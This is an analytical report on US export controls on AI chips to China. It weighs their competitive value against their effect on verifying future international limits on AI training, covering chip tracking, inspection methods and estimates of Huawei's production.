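# Export controls on AI chips as a competitive tool and as a basis for verifying later agreements

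## One supply chain, two uses

Export controls on AI chips are government rules that forbid firms to send the processors used in modern AI systems to certain buyers or countries without a licence. The United States has applied such rules to China since October 2022, mainly to keep its lead in AI. Researchers who study how states might agree to limit AI development think inspectors could verify compliance by counting the same chips and examining what they run. Both purposes depend on one supply chain, in which a few firms make nearly all the key products. Analysts disagree over whether the two uses can coexist for long, because cutting China off from foreign chips gives it more reason to make its own, which outsiders may find much harder to count.

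### Why chips are the thing to control

Building an AI system takes data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power, or "compute". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why compute is the easiest of these to govern. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm or dataset, and no one can recall the copies. A chip is a physical object that does one job at a time, and whoever holds it can deny others access by disconnecting it. An inspector can measure compute by counting chips and multiplying by their known speed, but no one can measure talent that way. Large clusters are also hard to miss because they use so much power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip the field uses as a yardstick, draws more than 25 megawatts before storage or cooling. Sastry, Heim and colleagues estimate that high-end AI chips for data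 centres made up about one in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022, so rules aimed at them can leave out phones and laptops.

Counting these chips is practical because only a few firms control several stages of their production. A company such as Nvidia designs the processor. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, prints it onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML builds. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that supply data fast enough to keep it from idling, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce HBM at scale. TSMC also dominates the packaging that joins processor and memory. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90%. Newcomers cannot easily enter the market, since the lithography machines alone took decades and billions of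 dollars to develop. A supply chain stage is called a chokepoint when so few firms or states control it that they can cut others off.

The narrow supply chain also leaves records that help trace chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, draw on data from the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Epoch attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller firms and unknown owners. Far fewer chips have been traced to a location. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million would remain unaccounted for even after further tracing. Any verification scheme would have to tolerate some hidden stock, meaning chips that the verifying side cannot count or locate.

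Compute may become harder to govern. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. As these gains compound, smaller clusters become worth hiding, whatever happens to the chip trade.

### What an export control does

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of goods, software and technology that exporters may not send to certain destinations without a licence. The list includes AI chips above a set performance threshold, so sellers must apply for a licence to ship them to those destinations, and BIS can refuse. The rules also cover products that foreign firms make with American technology, so they can restrict what a factory in Taiwan exports.

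The October 2022 controls barred sales to China of the chips most relevant to AI. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* explains that they also restricted design software, chipmaking equipment and its components, so that China could not easily make its own chips. BIS tightened the controls in October 2023 and December 2024. In April 2025 the government also blocked the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. A month later it withdrew the AI Diffusion Framework, a Biden-era rule meant to stop Chinese firms from getting restricted hardware through other countries. The government has continued to revise the rules since.

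### Denying and knowing

An export control succeeds if it keeps chips out of a rival's hands. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. It applies when the rival already has chips, and the verifier needs to know where they are and how they are being used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits this task into confirming that a state's declared uses are what it says they are and confirming that there are no undeclared uses, in hidden data centres or elsewhere. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), governments can rule out covert, dangerous development if they can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips are being used for something else. The United States can refuse to sell chips without China's cooperation,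 but China is unlikely to accept limits unless it can check American data centres too.

The two uses overlap in practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls depend on someone being able to confirm who is using a chip after the sale, spot diversion through third countries, and keep restricted buyers from renting equivalent compute in the cloud, and that the controls do not provide these abilities themselves. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe checks on a chip's location, user and use that could be in place in about a year, and say these could also help monitor future international agreements. Baker and colleagues see a benefit for exporters, because the US might not need to ban sales to whole countries if it could verify how foreign customers use its chips.

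In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) studied global networks in which most traffic runs through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub, and the domestic institutions to use it, gains two kinds of power. It can cut adversaries off from the network, which Farrell and Newman call the "chokepoint effect". Or it can leave adversaries connected and monitor their traffic, which they call the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else.

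Their payments example is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks. European and American banks opened it in 1973 to replace telegrams and telex, and by 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The USC Center on Public Diplomacy notes that the United States has found it useful for both sanctions and surveillance since the attacks of September 2001. A network that allows surveillance does not always allow exclusion. Farrell and Newman found that on the internet, Washington could require American firms to hand over data but had no comparable way to make them cut other countries off. Sanctions can also interfere with surveillance, since a bank cut off from SWIFT no longer sends messages there that could be read.

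Farrell and Newman worried that privileged states would overuse their position in a network. Other states stay only while they benefit on balance, and the more a privileged state exploits its position, the more they look for a way out. Farrell and Newman quote Vladimir Putin, who said of financial sanctions in 2014 that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". They saw signs of this in chips well before the AI controls. When Washington moved to exclude the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from global supply chains, Beijing appears to have begun a major rethink of its reliance on foreign chipmakers.

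Chips fit this scheme imperfectly because each chip passes through TSMC only once, whereas SWIFT carries every payment message. The hub provides a record of manufacture and first sale, which becomes outdated as owners resell and move the hardware, unless the chip itself can transmit updates.

### The argument against heavy use

From these pieces one can build a case that the United States, by using the controls hard to win a race, is wearing out something it will later need. The case has no single author. It runs in four steps:

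1. Verification of an AI agreement rests on the supply chain that the two sides now share.
2. Export controls speed up substitution, the replacement of foreign chips with chips that China designs or makes at home.
3. Outsiders will find those substitutes harder to count and monitor.
4. The loss of verifiability outweighs the competitive gain.

The claim about the shared supply chain has the firmest support. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, which they consider feasible because so few factories make the chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues (2025) propose that the authorities collect several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors. They reason that even a classified government programme probably bought its chips through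 traceable channels at some point. Barnett calls the concentration of the supply chain "a governance asset that should be actively preserved".

Sources disagree more about whether the controls push China to replace American chips with its own. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025) holds that blocking sales of chips like the H20 accelerates China's efforts to build a self-sufficient industry. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* argues that this happens because a shortage of American chips gives Huawei a larger market, which encourages it to invest. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) replies that the controls, which only took shape after 2019, did not start China's drive for self-sufficiency and make it much harder by withholding lithography tools, high-bandwidth memory and design software. Perry World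 House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* predicts that Beijing will go on subsidising domestic chips even if Washington pauses the controls, because Beijing knows the pause could end at any time.

These replies show that China would be building chips even without the controls, but not that it would be building them as fast. Subsidies can pay for factories, but a ban also gives Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. The effect depends heavily on the type of control. A ban on finished chips gives Chinese firms a reason to build their own, while a ban on chipmaking equipment deprives them of the tools to do so. Barnett favours equipment controls because they keep the supply chain narrow, so he accepts much of the reasoning about verification without concluding that controls in general are a mistake.

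Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that denying China AI chips strengthens its incentive to build a supply chain free of US involvement, which would be very difficult but could in time reduce anyone's ability to govern AI through compute. In 2019, according to ITIF, TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910 AI chip in Taiwan, so a firm outside China knew how many there were. Chips made in Chinese factories leave no such record abroad. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas expects Huawei to remove American components from its supply chain and Beijing to keep factory output and yields opaque. He thinks China may also hide the power draw of large clusters behind aluminium smelters. He made these forecasts by imagining himself as a Chinese planner, and he offers no case of a cluster concealed in this way.

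Substitution would probably do only partial damage, with more harm to counting chips at their source than to finding large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because such plants are too large and complex. Inspectors could therefore count Chinese chips at the factory, but they would need Beijing's consent, whereas the count once depended on TSMC's records. FDD observes that weaker domestic chips force Chinese firms to use more of them, with more power and larger data centres. This puts the firms at a competitive disadvantage, and it should also make large sites easier to spot from above.

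The least developed part is the weighing of lost verifiability against competitive gain. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* comes closest, arguing that US policy has blocked progress towards an international regime for AI safety, which cannot work without China. But it discusses diplomacy and shared safety rules, not whether anyone could still count the chips. On the competitive gain, Harithas projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 against China's 4.6 million, yet he also thought China could gather enough in one place to match the largest American training runs of the time. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) expects that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI. Even if everyone accepted the same figures for the US lead, the answer would depend on how likely the two governments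 are to sign an agreement, since anyone who thinks they never will would see no loss in declining verifiability.

Defenders of the controls reply that denying access to chips would make an agreement possible, since it gives Washington something to trade. The Cairo Review quotes an argument from this camp that isolated adversaries would eventually be "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world".

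## What a treaty limiting AI would need from the chips

If China made its own chips, the harm to verification would depend on what inspectors need from a chip. Some checks work only if the designer builds them in. Others rely on the factory's records, and several need only access to the data centre. A chip can also be Chinese by design, by manufacture or both. Huawei's Ascend 910 was Chinese only by design when TSMC made it in Taiwan. One way to sort the checks is to compare how the main proposals would verify a single rule, "no undeclared training run above a set size".

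### One rule, three tasks

Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that the chips carry out. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for any run above 10^22. The ban's limit is below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because algorithmic improvements keep producing more capable models from the same number of operations.

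A limit on operations can be converted into a limit on chips by using the chips' speed and the time they run. An H100 running at half its peak speed does about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them need a week to reach 10^22 and two years to reach 10^24. A cluster of 10,000 would reach 10^24 in 28 hours. The slowness of small clusters is partly why the draft agreement lets people keep up to 16 H100s, or other chips with the same computing power, outside monitored sites. A cluster of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own one.

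Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of such a rule into three tasks:

- Monitor declared chips, so that no registered site carries out a forbidden run.
- Track new chips from the factory until they reach a monitored site.
- Find hidden chips that already exist and that nobody has declared.

The tasks affect one another. If inspectors track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement starts, because no more can be hidden afterwards. Baker and colleagues add that a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest part, since a state that intends to cheat will choose the route with the least risk of detection.

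Under the draft agreement, each government would have 120 days to locate every cluster above the limit, move it to a declared site and hand over a register of the chips, with serial numbers where they exist. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. Most of this paperwork applies equally to Nvidia and Huawei chips, but the differences between them matter when the other side wants to check it.

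### Monitoring declared chips

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each could in principle verify the whole agreement by itself, so a failure in one would leave five others. One layer is on the chip, two use separate devices, and three depend on people.

| Layer | What it needs | What changes if the chips are Chinese-made |
|---|---|---|
| Functions built into the chip | The designer's help and a factory that inspectors trust | Works only if Chinese firms build the functions in and open their designs to scrutiny |
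| Network taps | Access to the data centre; for the strongest version, help from the hardware's designer | The basic version still works; the strongest needs Chinese firms to redesign hardware |
| Analog sensors, with re-running of declared work | Access to the data centre and a separate cluster that both sides trust | Still works, with wider margins of error on unfamiliar chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Protected contact with staff | Nothing |
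| Interviews | Access to staff | Nothing |
| National intelligence | No consent from the other side | Still works, but foreign suppliers have less to report |

The on-chip layer gives the clearest view of what a chip is doing, and it depends most on who made the chip. It starts with secure boot, which stops a chip from running unapproved low-level software. The approved software could make the chip sign a certificate for every job, recording which code and data produced which model. A second feature, confidential computing, would let one side test the other's model without seeing it. Huawei, Nvidia and Google have all published or announced work on confidential computing, so these features are not unique to American chips.

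Trust is the harder problem, because a certificate means little to an inspector who suspects that the manufacturer left a back door in the chip. Beijing could suspect Nvidia of this. Baker and colleagues think that disclosing chip designs extensively, and physically scanning finished chips to check that they match, might overcome this suspicion. They also doubt that current chips are secure enough, whoever makes them. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant security technology. Designers usually cannot repair a flaw in the circuits after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

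Neither Chinese nor American chips currently give inspectors what they would need to verify a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. It cites an estimate that a tamper-resistant meter for counting operations on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that another four years would pass before enough chips carried it. China's use of its own chips would hinder inspectors later, because Washington could order Nvidia to add a meter or a location check to every chip, including those sold to China, but it cannot give Huawei the same order.

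The two off-chip layers avoid much of this difficulty because inspectors can choose, examine and secure their own devices. A network tap logs a random sample of the data passing between parts of a cluster, and analysts compare the sample with the traffic the declared job should produce. Taps between servers can go onto existing equipment. But Baker and colleagues note that tapping every link between individual chips would mean redesigning advanced networking hardware, some of which shares a package with the AI chip, so the designer's help matters again for the most complete version. The taps also need unencrypted traffic or the key to decrypt it.

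Analog sensors measure power, heat or electromagnetic signals. They support a method called compute accounting, which works like an audit of a site's time:

1. The operator declares every job the site has run.
2. Inspectors re-run random segments of those jobs on a secure cluster and check that the claimed results come out.
3. They estimate from the sensor readings how much computing the site did in total.
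4. If the declared jobs account for nearly all of it, too little is left over for a secret training run.

How close the figures must come to "nearly all" depends on the treaty. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 278,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so the run would use just under 4% of them. At a site ten times larger, it would use 0.4%. Baker and colleagues expect off-chip methods to suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing, but an agreement that limits runs to 10^24 operations can tolerate little.

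The audit still works on unfamiliar chips, but it takes more work and has wider error bars. Inspectors have to know how much computing a given power reading represents, and they may want to re-run jobs on the same model of chip. A back door could distort that test if the chip's manufacturer can't be trusted. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could convert its code to run on the inspectors' hardware, and that the inspectors could build a model of the chip's performance from physical measurements. The inspectors could also emulate the chip in software, although one expert told Baker and colleagues that this multiplies the cost by about 10,000 and so works only for tiny samples.

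Simpler measurements are less reliable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software has recognised AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95% accuracy, but only where the operator cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested such software against deliberate attempts to disguise training. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart warn that a classifier trained on familiar hardware may also misjudge a country's proprietary chips. They propose giving inspectors temporary access to the code to record the signals that permitted jobs produce on the actual machines, though a government worried about espionage may refuse.

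Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limits on bandwidth. Training a large model across many chips requires them to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. A site could therefore group its chips in blocks of, say, 128, with fast links inside each block and outside links just fast enough to carry text. The blocks could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join in a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code, and it would matter little whose chips were in the racks. The limit would work only as long as training requires so much data exchange, and researchers are working to reduce that requirement.

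The three personnel layers could start soonest because they need no new technology. They depend on how hard it is to keep a large group of people quiet. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues cannot say how well these layers would work against a state that picks a small, loyal team and watches it closely, and they expect automation to shrink the teams. Where the chips come from hardly matters to these layers, though secret production at home would add chip engineers to the people who could talk.

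The draft agreement requires a site to power off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors then confirm that the chips stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the reliable last resort for declared chips because it doesn't depend on any feature of the hardware. It also gives countries some reason to make their chips easier to inspect, since they would otherwise lose the use of them.

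### Tracking new chips

According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 plants make the leading AI chips. The draft agreement would place monitors along the whole production line, from the memory and the processor through testing and packaging to final assembly. Any plant whose output they could not track would have to stop making AI chips. As a precedent, the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles allowed 13 years of inspections at former missile plants, where inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles that left. A chip's function is harder to judge from outside than a missile's, but current AI chips stand out for their large high-bandwidth memory and the circuits they devote to multiplying matrices.

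Inspectors need Beijing's consent to count chips at a Chinese plant, but not to read TSMC's records. This difference would shrink once an agreement was in force, because the draft obliges every party to admit monitors. Scher and colleagues consider production monitoring "quite feasible", while acknowledging that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion, but they assume that each government tracks chips properly at home. They leave open how the United States and China would check each other's tracking, a question that Chinese-made chips make more pressing.

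Foreign suppliers can also cut off a country's chips, so the draft agreement treats chips differently from the machines that make them. Members could normally sell each other chips, which stay useful for only a few years. Selling chipmaking equipment would need the unanimous consent of a council led by the United States and China, because a factory can keep producing for much longer. Scher and colleagues fear that a country might join, build up its own industry under the treaty's protection and then leave. The draft would require a departing state to give up its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment during a 12-month notice period, but North Korea's exit from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty shows that such a clause may achieve little. A country with its own factories would not run short of chips after leaving, as an importer would, so replacing imports with domestic chips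 weakens enforcement as well as counting.

Scher and Thiergart suggest extending export controls, because an agreement is easier to reach and to check when fewer countries hold large numbers of chips. They note that the extension could also hinder an agreement by speeding up China's own chip supply, but say the size of this effect is unclear.

### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten look for each method's "enforcement breaking point", the cluster size at which it stops working. The first two tasks have no obvious breaking point. Monitors watch declared chips individually and factories can number new ones individually, so a stricter limit makes both tasks more expensive but still possible. Very low limits might eventually make simpler, smaller factories matter, but these would still be easier to find than the data centres they supplied. The search for hidden chips fails first, because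 the smaller a data centre is, the more it looks like any other building.

Satellites can reliably detect a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. That figure rests on a single open study, whose classifier found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Large sites are recognisable by their cooling equipment, since a building of only 2,000 square metres does not normally need an array of cooling towers. At a tenth of the size, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and a cluster of 100 H100s fits in a shipping container.

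Electricity records also become less useful for finding smaller data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, but millions of ordinary commercial customers also draw power at that lower level. These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide data centres. If a state is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Intelligence agencies may do better than open research, but nobody outside them can say by how much.

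As algorithms improve, training a given model takes fewer chips. Scher and Thiergart assume a threefold gain each year, so a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years. Satellites could find the larger site but probably not the smaller one. Developers can also increasingly train a model across separate sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, which they expect to be effective only if the agreement is concerned with roughly 50,000 chips or more.

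This makes sales records more important. The draft agreement comes with ratings of how useful each method is for international verification at different cluster sizes. Satellites are rated very useful down to 10,000 H100s but only somewhat useful at 1,000, while supply-chain records are rated very useful down to 16. Whistleblower programmes have the same rating at every size, so they can also help with small clusters, but supply-chain records are the method most vulnerable to a change of supplier. Scher and colleagues would ask Huawei, Nvidia and AMD for their sales records. If Huawei also controlled the manufacturing records, or the government controlled both sets, there would be no independent records to check them against.

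Existing records of AI chips are uneven, as the best public count shows. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's totals of 20.2 million chips worldwide and 1.12 million attributed to China, but these are H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that it multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak speed relative to the H100, so two chips with half the H100's speed count as one. The number of physical chips in China could therefore be considerably higher than 1.12 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, which is consistent with these totals.

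Epoch AI can name the owner of chips held by the largest American companies, but it puts all Chinese customers in one group and leaves out smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. It also finds that Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the main source of China's AI computing power, measured by rated speed, so the share of the Chinese stock with foreign sales records is shrinking.

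Other estimates of Chinese compute are far higher. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two. One analyst added up chip shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and rented Western computing power, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Another worked backwards from the computing that China's AI industry seems to need and got 2.8 million, while warning that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. These figures differ from Epoch AI's partly because they count different things, but a verifier relying on public evidence would still not know whether to look for one million H100-equivalents or nearly three million.

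### What a 10% error would hide

Suppose outsiders estimate that China's factories made one million H100-equivalents before an agreement. They know roughly how much silicon the factories process, and they assume that 40% of the chips on it work. If the true share is 44%, the factories have made 1.1 million, and the estimate is 100,000 too low even if nobody hid any chips. The verifier could not tell an honest declaration of 1.1 million from a false declaration of one million with 100,000 chips kept back.

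An error of 10% is not a pessimistic assumption. Epoch AI's central estimate for Google's own AI chips is almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million, even though an American supplier helps make these chips and reports on them to investors.

How quickly 100,000 hidden chips could reach a treaty's limit on training depends on where the limit is set. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that set an outright limit: 10^24 FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in two more. The table shows how long a hidden stock would take to reach each limit if all the chips worked together at half their peak speed. These are worst cases, because chips scattered over many small sites would be slower.

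| Error in a count of one million | Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 116 days |
| 1% | 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 12 days | 116 days | 32 years |

If a foreign firm made the chips and shared its records, the remaining error might be only 1%, because the firm would have counted the chips individually. That figure is an assumption, but any careful factory records should be more accurate than an outsider's estimate of how many chips work. Under a limit of 10^27, the better count would lengthen a secret run from under four months to more than three years, giving whistleblowers and intelligence agencies far more time to notice it. Under a limit of 10^24, it would lengthen the run from an afternoon to a little over a day. For a secret run of that size to take a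 full year, the hidden stock would have to stay below 32 chips, an error of 0.003%, and sales records are unlikely to be that accurate.

A foreign supplier's records are most useful to a treaty with a high limit. A strict treaty would need to get most of its assurance from other sources, whoever made the chips. Scher and colleagues seem to accept this. Under their timetable, authorities would monitor all clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day and those above 100 by day 100, but would have two years to cover the rest. For secret state projects, they rely on intelligence and short-notice inspections.

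Good records also go out of date as owners move and resell their chips. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025, all from a supplier whose total output was well documented. Inspectors can subtract the chips they have found from a documented total to work out how many are still missing. With a domestic supplier, they would have to take the total on trust.

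Memory sales could partly substitute. As long as Chinese AI chips contain foreign high-bandwidth memory, the three suppliers' sales give a rough upper limit on how many chips China can have finished. This check would weaken as Chinese firms learned to make the memory themselves, and even before then it would miss memory that reached China by unrecorded routes.

Chinese chip production makes an agreement harder to verify mainly because of the chips made before it takes effect. Monitors inside a Chinese factory could count its new chips much as they would count TSMC's. They would have to reconstruct earlier production from Chinese records, and each year without an agreement adds to that stock. Chips wear out or become obsolete within several years, but better algorithms could more than make up for the loss. If half of a hidden stock failed over two years while algorithms improved threefold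 each year, the remaining half could train a model that would have needed four and a half times the original stock at the start. The draft agreement would ban much research on algorithms to prevent this, but that ban would be harder to verify than a count of chips.

Scher and Thiergart list tracking existing chips among the jobs governments should begin before they need a treaty, and suggest starting with resales of H100s. Only Beijing is in a position to keep a full record of chips from Chinese factories.

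## The controls since 2022 and China's own chips

The number of chips Chinese factories make before any agreement depends partly on which US controls are in force. Bans on finished AI chips raise demand for Chinese ones, while bans on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limit how many Huawei can make. The United States has applied both, and people who disagree about whether "the controls" speed up China's switch to its own chips are often talking about different rules.

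### More customers, fewer chips

Before 2022, China's chip programme was well funded but had too few willing customers. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites an estimate of $150 billion in public funding since 2014. The goal was for Chinese factories to supply 70% of the country's chips by the end of 2025, but they supplied only about 30%. Chinese firms preferred foreign chips because they were better, and years of official pressure did little to change that. The risk that Washington might cut off the supply gave these firms a reason to buy Chinese chips.

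The change is clearest in AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saying of China that "we have now dropped to zero", though Beijing's own limits on buying Nvidia's H200 also contributed. Huawei's new customers bring it revenue and could also help improve its software. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia's software improved because leading AI companies kept pushing it to its limits and exposing its faults. Chinese companies have not yet done this for Huawei on a large scale. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

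Equipment controls limit what China's chip factories can make. SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses. It prints its finest circuits with an older type of machine, using several passes for each layer, which takes longer and causes more defects. Epoch AI expects this to hold SMIC to roughly the 5-nanometre generation until at least 2030. It also finds that SMIC's best current process fits half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the process TSMC will use for Nvidia's Rubin. Tom's Hardware reports a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, while TSMC needs about three for a comparable one.

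Defects are a particular problem for AI chips because these chips use large pieces of silicon, called dies, and a single flaw can ruin a die. If 70% of a factory's 137-square-millimetre phone-chip dies work, then with the same density of flaws, about 35% of dies would work at 400 square millimetres and only about 18% at 665 square millimetres. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the 910C, uses 665-square-millimetre dies. Epoch AI thinks the higher yield is why Huawei chose the 400-square-millimetre size for its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, even though the 950 is slower than the 910C by the US regulatory measure.

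High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is even scarcer than working dies. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that HBM would replace SMIC's die production as the main bottleneck by the end of the year. BIS restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT had barely begun to make its own.

*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, concludes from these shortages that if Huawei can already sell every chip it can make, losing some customers would not reduce its output. By the same logic, a ban on Nvidia's chips adds little to Huawei's output while the equipment and HBM controls hold, which weakens the case against such bans. But this applies only in the short run, because Huawei's sales also help pay for the factories that will eventually ease the shortage.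 Epoch AI cites forecasts that CXMT will increase its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. As memory becomes easier to get, Huawei's output will depend more on demand.

The HBM control has also changed what Huawei makes. The 950PR, a version of the Ascend 950, seems to use a slower kind of memory that CXMT already makes in quantity. It has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so Huawei aims it at processing prompts, which takes more arithmetic and less data movement than generating answers. Huawei reportedly plans to ship 750,000 of them in 2026, about half its total output. The control has probably reduced China's chip output, but it has also encouraged a design that inspectors could not count by tracking foreign HBM sales.

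### Foreign parts in Chinese chips

Many of the chips that Huawei has sold since 2022 were designed in China but made abroad. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls. That was enough for almost 1.5 million 910C chips, which contain two dies each. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million worth of wafers through a proxy company, Sophgo. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites SemiAnalysis' figures for Huawei's shipments, which were about 507,000 chips in 2024 and a projected 805,000 in 2025. It says much of this production relied on the stockpile of TSMC dies.

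Huawei stockpiled memory too. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms bought 13 million HBM stacks in the last months of 2024, before the restrictions took effect, and that Huawei got about 80% of them. IFP reported in October 2025 that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. It concluded that China might not yet have made such chips at home in volume. These findings are hard to reconcile with Huawei's August 2025 claim, which ITIF (2025) repeats, that it had built an entire ecosystem independent of US technology.

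Huawei's rising sales in 2024 and 2025 are therefore weak evidence that Chinese factories had replaced foreign ones, and better evidence of how well Huawei evaded the controls. This evasion did less damage to later verification than domestic production would have, because TSMC and the memory makers could still say how many parts they made.

Both stockpiles were due to run out in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese suppliers can provide enough HBM for about 240,000 Ascends this year, but *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was making HBM in volume yet. Huawei was nevertheless shipping HBM without naming its source. It could be leftover stock, smuggled memory or early output from a Chinese partner, and each would have different implications for counting the chips.

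### Estimates of Huawei's output

In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, told the Senate banking committee in June that Huawei would probably produce 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, compared with about 6.89 million from all US chip companies. The B300 was Nvidia's flagship chip when the estimate was made.

These numbers come from IFP's October 2025 report, so they were eight months old when Feith used them. IFP took the high number from Bloomberg and the low one from SemiAnalysis, which expected manufacturing bottlenecks to cut Huawei's output by more than half in 2026. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* summarises a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make as many as 1.6 million dies in 2026. That would be enough for 800,000 two-die chips, or exactly 160,000 B300s at IFP's rate of five 910Cs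 to one B300. The top of Feith's range therefore seems to be Huawei's own production target.

Epoch AI's newer estimate is higher. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s in computing power, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million chips equal to 23 million H100s. It arrived at Huawei's total by adding up what each source of memory could support:

- 750,000 950PRs, which need no HBM
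- 430,000 910Cs, using stockpiled and smuggled HBM
- 240,000 950DTs, the higher-bandwidth version of the 950, using Chinese HBM
- 80,000 950DTs using smuggled HBM

The Wall Street Journal has also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million. Epoch AI describes its smuggling figures as highly speculative. If Downing is right about Chinese HBM, some of the 240,000 chips may not exist, or may contain memory from elsewhere.

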